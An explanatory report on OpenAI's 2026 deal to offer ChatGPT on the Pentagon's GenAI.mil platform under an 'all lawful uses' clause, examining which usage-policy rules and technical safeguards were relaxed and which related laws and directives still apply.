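# OpenAI's 2026 agreement to relax ChatGPT restrictions for Pentagon staff on GenAI.mil

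## What OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed in February 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply a version of ChatGPT to the US Department of Defense. It would run on GenAI.mil, a web platform where the department's staff use commercial AI models for unclassified work. Two days after the announcement, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also agreed to remove many of the restrictions it normally places on users. The deal came during a dispute between the department and AI companies over whether suppliers may limit how the military uses their models.

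The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, and the department's press releases use that name, although a formal change requires an act of Congress. This report calls it the Pentagon.

### GenAI.mil and the 2025 contract

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a single product, a government edition of Google's Gemini. Officials promised further models for all civilians, contractors and military personnel when they announced the launch in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), a release from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's hub for AI projects. Staff need a common access card, the department's standard identity card, to log in, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*. A green banner at the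 top of the page reminds them what they may share there.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that when GenAI.mil launched, staff found a pop-up on their computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI", and at least one senior Army official's office wondered whether hackers had put it there. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cleared up the confusion in a memo, writing that he expected every member of the department to log in and use AI daily. By early February, all the main military services, from the Army to the Space Force, had adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred generative AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*.

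OpenAI was already a Pentagon supplier before February 2026. On 16 June 2025, the two announced a contract worth up to $200 million to develop prototypes of advanced AI for back-office work and what the Pentagon calls warfighting. The Pentagon legally committed just under $2 million at the time of award and expected the work to finish in July 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO*. An official at the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, said the aim was to prototype "agents", programs that carry out mundane office tasks with some independence. Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI received similar contracts within weeks.

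In June 2025, an OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that every military use had to comply with the company's usage policies, and that those policies prohibited developing or using weapons.

It is unclear whether the February 2026 deal was legally a new contract or an extension of that contract, because neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon explained this in its February announcement. The Pentagon later described ChatGPT's arrival on GenAI.mil as the "adoption phase" of a partnership dating from 2025, which suggests continuity.

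### Two announcements and a Reuters report

OpenAI and the Pentagon announced the agreement on Monday 9 February 2026. The Pentagon's release, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*, was mostly about the platform's growth, with over a million unique users in two months and no downtime. Officials promised to make ChatGPT available to all three million personnel but did not mention restrictions.

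OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) describes a custom version of ChatGPT running in government cloud facilities, for work such as summarising policy documents, drafting procurement papers and producing compliance checklists. OpenAI said that data from GenAI.mil would stay inside the government's environment and that it would not use the data to train its public models. It also wrote that the models would have safeguards "supporting all lawful uses", but did not say that it had made any concessions.

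Reuters reported on 11 February, in a story that The Jerusalem Post carried, that OpenAI had agreed to remove many of its typical user restrictions, though some guardrails remained. Reuters did not list the restrictions or the guardrails. It also reported that Google and xAI had earlier struck similar deals. OpenAI told the agency that its agreement covered unclassified use through GenAI.mil and that anything further would need a new or modified agreement.

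"Restrictions" can mean several things here, because an AI company can limit its customers in different ways. One is a usage policy, the company's written rules on what customers may do with its models. Customers who ignore the policy are in breach of contract, but the model may still answer their requests.

A refusal happens in the conversation, when the model declines to answer because its developers trained it to treat that kind of request as unsafe or forbidden, whatever the contract allows. If an ammunition officer asks for a summary of a manual on storing explosives, the policy might permit the request, but the model might still decline because it resembles one from somebody building a bomb. Deleting a clause from the policy would not help the officer, but retraining the model would, even if the policy stayed the same.

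Companies also run filters and monitors around a model, which can block or flag a request even if the model would have answered it. "Guardrail" is the general word for technical safeguards, whether trained into the model or run around it. Reuters may have used the word in that sense, or to mean the parts of the usage policy that remained in force. It is unclear from the February coverage whether OpenAI had changed its rules, its model or both.

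The Reuters story that reported the OpenAI deal was mainly about networks. The US military keeps classified information, which the government has formally marked as secret at some level, on separate networks for people with the right clearance. It can use these networks for mission planning and weapons targeting, and typically uses unclassified ones for administration. GenAI.mil is on the unclassified side, though its tools may handle what the government calls controlled unclassified information, which *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) describes as sensitive material that is not classified but still needs specific safeguards.

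On 10 February Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told technology executives at a White House event that the military wanted AI models on both unclassified and classified networks, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to Reuters. Reuters reported that the Pentagon was pressing the companies to drop many of their standard restrictions on classified networks as well. Pentagon officials argued that they should be free to use commercial AI tools in any way that American law allowed. Anthropic was then the only one of these companies whose models were available in classified settings, through third parties, and the government still had to follow its usage policies there. AI researchers warned that plausible-sounding errors could be deadly in classified settings.

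Michael's remarks were in line with what Hegseth had already promised. *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* (Lopez) reports a January speech in which the secretary said that leading models would "very soon" be on every unclassified and classified network in the department. He added that the Pentagon would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that in September 2026 James Mazol, a senior research official, still described the move to the secret and top secret networks as yet to come.

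The February agreement covered the least sensitive part of a much larger plan. Its terms may show what the Pentagon hoped to obtain elsewhere, but they do not apply to classified work, according to OpenAI's statement to Reuters.

### The wait until August

The February announcement gave no date for Pentagon staff to get ChatGPT, as DefenseScoop reported that day, and they did not have it that week. Work on a version fit for controlled unclassified information began only that month, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026).

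Four months later, the product had still not launched. On 16 June, Mohammed Husain, who leads delivery of OpenAI's cyber work, told a conference that he expected to go live "extremely soon", with a bigger announcement in early July, according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (2026). The Pentagon opened the service, under the name ChatGPT Mil, on 31 August 2026, about eight weeks later than forecast and 203 days after the February announcement. The Department of War's launch release lists chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular task) as the core features, with others to follow.

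Nextgov reported months of security testing but gave no specific cause for the missed July date. A former defence official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous". Engineers have to find the computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, assemble the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask of it. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's information technology, builds the environment. The National Security Agency then looks for ways an attacker could get into that environment or the model could get out of it.

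This was not slow by Pentagon standards. New software needs a formal authority to operate, and Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, has said that getting one can take up to two years (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

Because of the delay, ordinary staff could not use ChatGPT on GenAI.mil until the end of August. Commentators who wrote about the deal before then relied on announcements and press reports, and had no record of how the product behaved in use.

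Some of the February reports wrongly said that Grok, xAI's chatbot, was already on the platform. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil*, for instance, said the Pentagon had added it on 22 December. The mistake probably came from a Department of War release of that date, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, which announced an agreement with xAI and a target of early 2026 for the first deployment. Hegseth then said in January that Grok would go live later that month, which probably added to the confusion.

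ChatGPT did not go live on GenAI.mil in February. In late April, DefenseScoop (2026) still listed both Grok and ChatGPT as planned additions. The Pentagon launched Grok, by then branded Starshield AI, on the same day as ChatGPT Mil, according to a separate Department of War release. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) confirms that Gemini was the only product from a big AI company on GenAI.mil until 31 August. Anthropic's Claude remained absent after the company's quarrel with the Pentagon over terms.

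### Three million staff and 1.7 million users

Most accounts of the deal mention three million people, which is the size of the Pentagon's workforce, including service members, civil servants and contractors. All of them are entitled to use GenAI.mil, but not all of them do. OpenAI's announcement did not make this distinction and called GenAI.mil a platform "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel". In a release the same day, the Pentagon reported just over one million unique users.

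A unique user is anyone who has used the platform at least once, including people who never came back, so the total can only grow. It reached 1.2 million in April and, according to Michael in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), 1.5 million by 12 June. By late June, CDAO was reporting more than 1.6 million. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) put the total at close to 1.7 million at the start of July. When the Pentagon launched Grok and ChatGPT Mil at the end of August, it gave "over 1.7 million", a little over half the workforce. All of those people had joined while Gemini was the only model on offer, so the figure doesn't measure demand for ChatGPT.

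Regular use is much lower. In September, Mazol said that about 500,000 of the 1.7 million seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day", according to Harper. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes the June total as 1.5 million *daily* users, which is hard to reconcile with Mazol's estimate. The 80,000 in that headline is also a doubtful starting point for GenAI.mil. Mazol used the number for Pentagon staff who were using any generative AI when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025, eleven months before the platform existed.

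One later figure does not fit the series. On 24 September, two days after Mazol spoke, Defense One published *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), which attributed the number to a top Pentagon official. If both figures count the same thing, one week's users can't outnumber the 1.7 million reported as the total to date. The 1.7 million may have been out of date, because officials had been repeating it since early July and two new chatbots had arrived in the meantime. Or the weekly figure may count something other than individual people, such as visits. If the higher number is right, about two-thirds of the workforce used the platform in a single week, which is hard, though not impossible, to reconcile with half a million near-daily users. Both September figures are for GenAI.mil as a whole and do not separate people using ChatGPT Mil from those using Gemini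 or Grok.

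## Which restrictions were relaxed and which stayed

OpenAI has four separate ways to stop ChatGPT from helping with even a routine, lawful and unclassified task on GenAI.mil, such as drafting an Army contracting officer's purchase request for artillery shells. The February agreement may have changed some of them but not others.

OpenAI's usage policy prohibits customers from using its services to procure weapons. Under the ordinary terms, an officer who did so would be in breach, though that would matter only if OpenAI found out and acted.

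The model might also refuse or only partly answer a request, even if the policy allows it. In a May letter to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) described technical guardrails that "refuse, limit, or redirect" requests, so the officer might get half a draft, or general procurement advice that leaves out the shells.

Filters and monitoring are another kind of restriction. A common filter is a classifier, a separate program that scores what users type and what the model answers for signs of forbidden use. It can stop a request before the model receives it, hold back the answer, or let both through and flag the user's account for human review. OpenAI runs automated detection on its ordinary users and revokes access when it catches people planning violence, according to its *Our commitment to community safety*.

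Finally, OpenAI can withdraw the service or not offer it on some networks. Under the February deal, for example, officers on classified networks could not use ChatGPT at all.

Each of these works independently of the others. If the model were retrained to answer the officer, a classifier could still block the draft.

### What OpenAI ordinarily forbids

When OpenAI made the deal, its *Usage policies* (2025), in effect since 29 October 2025, prohibited customers from using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons). They also prohibited use for "terrorism or violence" and the "destruction, compromise, or breach of another's system or property". Read literally, these prohibitions cover much of what armed forces exist to do.

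On surveillance, customers may not "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. They may not build facial recognition databases without consent, use biometrics to identify people in public spaces in real time, or predict who will commit a crime from personal traits or profiling alone. Another clause bars "automation of high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review", and those areas include national security.

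One clause, specific to governments, bars customers from using the services for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". OpenAI presumably gave that approval when it joined GenAI.mil, so it would not have had to lift this clause. But in 2025 the weapons clause had no exception for uses that OpenAI approved.

OpenAI has since revised the policy. *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, keeps the weapons and surveillance clauses word for word but extends the approval clause to law enforcement. The rule on human review now covers high-stakes "actions", including transactions and submissions, as well as decisions.

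The larger change is a new passage saying that OpenAI may grant "specific partners case-by-case exceptions to certain restrictions", for example for national security work. An exception may need written terms, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. Even then, customers must keep human judgment over the use of force and may not carry out mass domestic surveillance. OpenAI took these limits from principles it had published in July.

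OpenAI's published policy now describes a mechanism by which the company might relax its rules for the Pentagon. The policy had no such passage in February, so any exemption for GenAI.mil would have had to be in the contract, which neither party has released in full.

### How the written rules changed before 2026

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's policy prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm and listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. That day the company removed "military and warfare" in a general rewrite of the page, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. The new policy still barred customers from using the service to harm themselves or others, and it still gave developing or using weapons as an example of prohibited harm. OpenAI's changelog for that date mentions clearer wording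 and "more service-specific guidance", but not the military.

OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was easier to grasp. Felix later added by email that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, and cited a plan to make cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, suspected that the new wording let OpenAI support a military's infrastructure as long as it avoided developing weapons, narrowly defined.

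The Pentagon contract of June 2025 was largely for administrative work. OpenAI's announcement said that its usage policies applied to all of it, so on paper the Pentagon was treated like any other customer. Kundu pointed out in *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* that by then the policies no longer ruled out military use as such.

In 2023, while OpenAI still banned military use of its models, the Pentagon had access to them through Microsoft. Microsoft had a licence to sell them on its Azure cloud service, where OpenAI's policies did not apply in the same way, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, which relied on accounts from OpenAI employees.

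OpenAI's weapons rule became broader before the Pentagon asked for "all lawful uses", a request that would require OpenAI to set the rule aside. Felix had described the 2024 version as covering the development and use of weapons. By October 2025, OpenAI had added procurement and explicitly named conventional weapons.

OpenAI's announcement of 9 February 2026 left out the usage policies that it had cited in June 2025, and referred instead to "supporting all lawful uses." This change is some evidence that OpenAI relaxed its written rules, but a press announcement is not a contract, and OpenAI might have left the policies out for brevity.

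### Three accounts of the deal

In a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters wrote only one sentence about the removed user restrictions and the remaining guardrails. It gave no source for that sentence, although it cited two unnamed people for Emil Michael's remarks to technology executives.

The reporters' wording may show which restrictions were relaxed and which stayed. A few paragraphs earlier, they wrote that AI companies limit harm by building safeguards into their models and by asking customers to follow guidelines. If they kept to that distinction, the "user restrictions" that were removed were guidelines, and the "guardrails" that stayed were in the model. But they may not have kept to it, because in the next line they describe Pentagon officials bristling at "such restrictions", which seems to mean both.

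Citing people briefed on the matter, Albergotti (2026) reported in the Semafor article *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the Pentagon wanted its staff to have the technology for "all lawful uses". Albergotti took this to mean that OpenAI could not impose restrictions based on what it or its employees found morally or technically acceptable. OpenAI accepted the clause, but it was offering the military the same ChatGPT available to everyone else, with the standard guardrails, so the model "could by default refuse some prohibited prompts".

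Albergotti also reported that Google and xAI had accepted the clause earlier and had "even removed some model-level restrictions". Albergotti was thus treating the contract clause and the model's behaviour as separate concessions. On this account, Google and xAI made both, while OpenAI made only the first.

OpenAI had taken months to decide. Albergotti reported that the company was unsure whether its employees would accept the deployment, since some people at AI companies fear that the military will misuse their models in combat or use them for purposes they oppose. Google had agreed quickly, which gave its competitors an argument to use when recruiting people with those fears. But some OpenAI employees thought it important to supply the military so that xAI's Grok would not gain an advantage, according to one person familiar with the discussions.

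Keeping the standard guardrails would have made the deal easier to defend inside OpenAI, although Albergotti did not give this as the reason for keeping them. If the people who briefed Semafor worked for OpenAI, they had a motive to stress that the guardrails remained. Neither the companies nor the Pentagon immediately responded to Semafor's questions.

OpenAI's own account is the hardest to interpret. The company wrote that the models on GenAI.mil had safeguards "at the model and platform level to promote robustness and reliability", and again used the phrase about supporting all lawful uses. Robustness and reliability are about whether a system works properly under strain, so a reliable model could still help with anything. Saying that the safeguards "support" all lawful uses might mean that they never block such uses, and then ChatGPT would have to stop refusing some requests it normally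 refuses. Or OpenAI might have been repeating the contract term in a sentence about something else.

The three accounts are consistent if OpenAI dropped many of its written rules but kept its technical safeguards. Reuters would then be right that many user restrictions had gone and that guardrails remained, since most of OpenAI's rules for users are in its usage policy. Semafor would also be right on both counts, and OpenAI could truthfully say that its models had safeguards. This is an inference, as none of the three sources describes the deal in quite this way.

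In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which defended a separate agreement for classified networks, OpenAI claimed that it had been, and remained, unwilling to "remove key technical safeguards" to improve performance on national security work. It criticised other laboratories for having cut their guardrails and "relied primarily on usage policies". A company that held this view would rather relax written restrictions than remove classifiers. But OpenAI published the statement later in the month, on 28 February, when it was defending itself against critics, and it was writing about a different contract.

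OpenAI may also have loosened the model, and "some guardrails" may mean whatever was left afterwards. Reuters's wording fits this reading and OpenAI's sentence is too vague to rule it out, but Semafor would have to be wrong about the standard guardrails. The Pentagon did want a more compliant model at some point. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) quotes a contract document that asks for "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI says it rejected this language and the Pentagon says no active contract contains it.

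It seems more likely that the technical safeguards stayed, at least in February. Of the three, only Albergotti addresses the model's behaviour directly, and the contrast he draws with Google and xAI would make little sense if OpenAI had removed them. But this rests on anonymous sources in one article.

The Intercept found that the consumer version of ChatGPT refused to help prioritise targets for drone strikes on enemy combatants, although such strikes can be lawful in war. If Pentagon staff have the standard ChatGPT under a contract for "all lawful uses", they would be allowed to ask for that help but would still not get it.

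### "Same ChatGPT" or "custom version"

Semafor and OpenAI seem to disagree on whether the military would get the same ChatGPT as civilians. Semafor's Albergotti wrote that it would, while OpenAI announced a "custom version". If OpenAI had customised the model, its guardrails might not be the standard ones.

Both descriptions could be true. A chatbot consists of a model and other parts, including the interface, file storage, search function, filters and servers. A government edition needs its own servers and logins anyway, and OpenAI could have customised those without changing the model.

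Officials' statements when ChatGPT Mil opened in August did not settle whether it uses a different model from the commercial product. A defence official told Nextgov that it was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". This could mean a different model, but it may refer to where the data is stored, since the official was explaining why controlled unclassified information cannot go on a commercial system. Vincent reported that the service opened with a model named GPT-5.4 Terra and would soon move to GPT-5.6 Terra, which a person familiar with OpenAI's work called the company's latest frontier model. This suggests that ChatGPT Mil uses OpenAI's general models rather than one made for the military.

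However, users can tell little about a model's guardrails from its name. OpenAI could make GPT-5.4 Terra more permissive by training it further, changing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, or loosening the filters around it. Users would see the same name but fewer refusals. OpenAI could also have gone further and supplied a custom model. Kundu reported that its government programme, launched in June 2025, offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis".

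The February descriptions are even weaker evidence because Semafor was describing a product that staff could not use for another six months, and OpenAI could have tightened or relaxed its guardrails in the meantime. When the service opened, Joe Larson, who runs OpenAI's government business, promised "clear safeguards, meaningful human judgment, and accountability for high-stakes decisions" in a statement to Nextgov, but he did not say whether the safeguards were the same ones civilians get.

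### The rules that probably gave way

No source, including Reuters, Semafor, OpenAI and the Pentagon, has listed the lifted rules one by one. The Intercept sued for the Pentagon's contract papers with four AI companies and received more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes some clauses from those pages but no list of waived usage rules.

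One can guess at some of the changes by comparing OpenAI's policy with the law. A promise to allow all lawful uses matters only where OpenAI's rules are stricter than the law. It doesn't affect the ban on child sexual abuse material, for instance, because that material is illegal whatever the contract says. But it could affect the ban on "deceit", since armed forces may lawfully deceive an enemy.

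The ban on weapons procurement is the restriction most likely to have been relaxed. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT on GenAI.mil for "drafting and reviewing procurement and contracting materials", and the Pentagon regularly buys weapons. An officer who used ChatGPT to draft a contract for artillery shells would have breached the October 2025 policy. OpenAI must have either waived the clause or interpreted it as not covering routine paperwork, unless it expected contracting staff to use ChatGPT only for purchases other than weapons.

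It is unclear whether the rule on human review still applies to GenAI.mil. In its letter to Amnesty, OpenAI wrote that its policies had long prohibited automating high-stakes national security decisions without appropriate human review, and that its restrictions "apply to users and deployments of OpenAI services". It mentioned no exemption for GenAI.mil. Either the rule survived the February deal, in which case "all lawful uses" did not override the whole policy, or OpenAI left a relevant exemption out of the letter. OpenAI also listed red lines that it says are in its agreement with the Pentagon, but did not specify whether it meant the GenAI.mil deal or the later classified one.

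OpenAI told Reuters that the deal covers only unclassified use. This limit on where the model runs is the only one that has been plainly stated in public.

OpenAI's power to suspend the service is less certain. Under the policy in force in February, OpenAI reserved the right to withhold access where it reasonably believed this necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". Its July principles go further, warning that sustained misalignment with a partner may lead OpenAI to "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership". *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that the principles cover OpenAI's existing work with the Pentagon. But a company's own principles do not override a contract it has already signed, and nobody has disclosed whether the February agreement lets OpenAI switch ChatGPT off.

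It is also unclear who watches for misuse. OpenAI promised to keep GenAI.mil data inside the government's environment but did not say whether its own staff could see conversations that a filter had flagged. If they can't, the filters may still block requests, but OpenAI would have to rely on the Pentagon to report breaches of whatever written rules remain. For the classified networks, OpenAI said it would run and update the classifiers itself so that it could independently check whether the military was following the terms. It made no such promise when it announced the GenAI.mil deal.

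## What "all lawful uses" permits

A company that accepts an "all lawful uses" clause promises not to forbid any use that the law allows. On GenAI.mil, OpenAI can still object to a Pentagon task because it is illegal, but not because it is distasteful, dangerous or bad for the company's reputation.

The "all lawful uses" clause doesn't make illegal acts legal, and it doesn't entitle every user to do whatever the Pentagon as a whole may do. Commanders can still forbid their own staff a use that OpenAI permits. The model may also keep refusing requests that the clause covers, because a contract term doesn't itself change the model's behavior.

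### Hegseth's memo of 9 January 2026

The Pentagon's demand for this term comes from a Department of War (2026) memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, which Hegseth sent to senior leaders and commanders a month before the OpenAI deal. Most of its six pages are about speed. Hegseth wanted the latest models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made GenAI.mil one of seven priority projects. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

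The clause comes near the end, in a passage that redefines "responsible AI". Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He ordered the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. OpenAI's phrase is "all lawful uses", and nothing suggests that the difference matters.

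Hegseth did not define "lawful" or name anyone to settle disagreements about it. Defense One (2026) took the phrase to mean that a use of AI need only meet the legal standard the department applies to force in general, not a stricter one for machines. Dalton, a commentator quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, worried that contractors could claim the same freedom with the Pentagon's intelligence data. That reading seems strained, because Hegseth's order directly follows a sentence about military applications and does not mention what suppliers may do with data.

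It is unclear whether Hegseth wanted to remove only written rules, as the words "usage policy" suggest, or technical safeguards too. Tillipman, a procurement lawyer at George Washington University, argues in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that his words can reasonably be read as covering both. On this reading, the Pentagon does not want to rely on a model that refuses a lawful request because of its maker's safety policy. If that reading is right, the ChatGPT that Semafor described in February, with its standard guardrails, gave Hegseth only part of what he had asked for.

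### No public standard clause

The 180-day deadline passed on 8 July 2026, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. In February its new contract language was "not yet publicly released", according to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), and no standard clause seems to have been published since. OpenAI accepted the term five months before the deadline, so the wording it agreed to may differ from any the Pentagon later adopted.

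The wording varied between deals. In early May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, to put AI on classified networks. GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* describes these as covering "lawful operational purposes". The word "operational" may or may not narrow the permission.

The nearest public text is a civilian AI clause drafted early in 2026 by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of ‘All Lawful Use’* reports that the clause included an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a supplier's system for any lawful government purpose. According to Tillipman, the draft would also have prohibited AI systems from refusing to produce outputs because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". This goes well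 beyond a promise not to object, because the supplier would breach the contract whenever its model refused on policy grounds.

GSA's revised draft in June dropped the sweeping licence and required officials to give a supplier written notice and a chance to fix a problem before ending a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Neither draft governs GenAI.mil, but they show how much can depend on the wording around "lawful". The equivalent wording in OpenAI's February agreement is not public.

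### What still binds the user

Pentagon staff still have to follow government rules when a supplier's rules no longer apply. The Pentagon can rewrite some of these government rules whenever it likes, but others are outside its control.

The Pentagon can't change the Constitution or acts of Congress itself, though it can lobby for different statutes. The Fourth Amendment, for example, protects people from unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act bars troops from enforcing domestic law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Judges can also reject the Pentagon's reading of existing statutes.

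The agreement can't override the law of war. Under long-standing custom and treaties such as the Geneva Conventions, forces may attack only military targets and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect. But the Pentagon's own lawyers write the manual that explains these rules to American forces, and courts rarely review targeting decisions.

The president can change other rules without Congress, such as Executive Order 12333, which has limited what intelligence agencies may collect about Americans since 1981. The attorney general has to approve the order's detailed procedures, so a defence secretary can't loosen them alone.

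Pentagon directives are the easiest to change, because the secretary or deputy secretary can amend them. In the January memo, Hegseth also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to "waive non-statutory requirements", by which he presumably meant the Pentagon's internal rules.

Whether a use that breaks a directive still counts as "lawful" is debatable. Service members commit an offence under military law if they disobey a lawful general order or regulation, so one can argue that the clause doesn't cover anything such a regulation forbids. But the Pentagon could amend the regulation on Monday and have a lawful use on Tuesday. A supplier that relies on the word "lawful" has accepted a limit that its customer can partly move. (In its later contract for classified networks, OpenAI tried to deal with this by naming particular laws and policies.)

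### Directive 3000.09 and NSPM-11

Commentators on military AI mention Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems, more than any other internal Pentagon rule. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the Pentagon last revised it in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

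"Appropriate" does not mean that a person has to approve each strike, and the directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Senior officials have to review most of them before development and again before the military fields them, but the deputy secretary can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense (2023) and other reporters that it was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch agreed that little had changed, and its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily judge how strict they are.

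The directive has little direct bearing on GenAI.mil. If an engineer uses ChatGPT to draft the specification for an autonomous drone, the directive covers the drone and not the chatbot. This could change if the definitions change, and they are in dispute (Tan 2026, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, for instance, proposes treating the software behind a kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. A language model that helped to rank targets might then fall under the directive.

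President Trump ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09 on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update it, and told him to review it every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the latest public one. Congress might still write some limits into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules, but that approval does not make them law.

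Trump also wrote in NSPM-11 that national security agencies must not use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Unlawful surveillance was already illegal, but "unauthorized" may extend the ban to officials who skip an internal approval that no statute requires. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, accused the White House of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law. The memorandum creates no right enforceable in court, so people who thought the military had wrongly watched them would have to sue under some other law.

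Presidential rules can also be revoked quickly. NSPM-11 rescinded a Biden memorandum and its associated guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights such as free speech. Such tracking may well still be illegal, but the AI-specific rule against it no longer applies.

The most important provisions of NSPM-11 for suppliers require agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American forces depend, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), lawyers at Crowell & Moring took these to be companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". The text is a little narrower, because it requires a repeated pattern of conduct and lets agency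 heads grant waivers of up to a year.

Still, a filter that blocks a lawful request in a sense "prevents use". OpenAI could reply that the same sentence contains the words "without Federal Government knowledge and approval", and that the Pentagon knew about its guardrails when it bought ChatGPT. The grammar leaves unclear whether those words cover every kind of interference or only modifications to the system. Either way, technical safeguards that OpenAI kept in February became harder to defend in June.

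### Three constructed examples

The following requests are invented examples of what Pentagon staff might ask ChatGPT to do under an "all lawful uses" clause.

A contracting officer might ask ChatGPT to draft a public notice inviting bids for mortar rounds. OpenAI's ban on weapons procurement would probably rule this out for an ordinary customer. The "all lawful uses" clause permits it, because the law allows such notices and generally requires them for larger purchases.

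The draft could still create a legal problem if, for example, it described the rounds so narrowly that only one manufacturer could supply them. The contracting officer and the agency's lawyers would be the first to decide whether it did. But a rival manufacturer with money at stake could also read the notice and protest to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, which normally rules within 100 days.

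Suppose a military analyst has a file of phone locations inside the United States that the Pentagon bought from a data broker. The broker collected the locations from ordinary apps and removed the names. The analyst asks ChatGPT to write a program that works out where each phone is overnight, matches the address to property records and lists each phone's likely owner.

Using location data from an app to identify people conflicts with OpenAI's rules on private information, because someone who lets a weather app see their location has not authorised the Pentagon to identify them.

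The law is unclear on whether the government needs a warrant to buy people's location records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. The court did not consider purchases of similar records on the open market. In 2021, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data that anyone could buy. The House of Representatives passed a bill in April 2024 to stop intelligence and law enforcement agencies from buying such data without a court order, but the Senate never voted on it.

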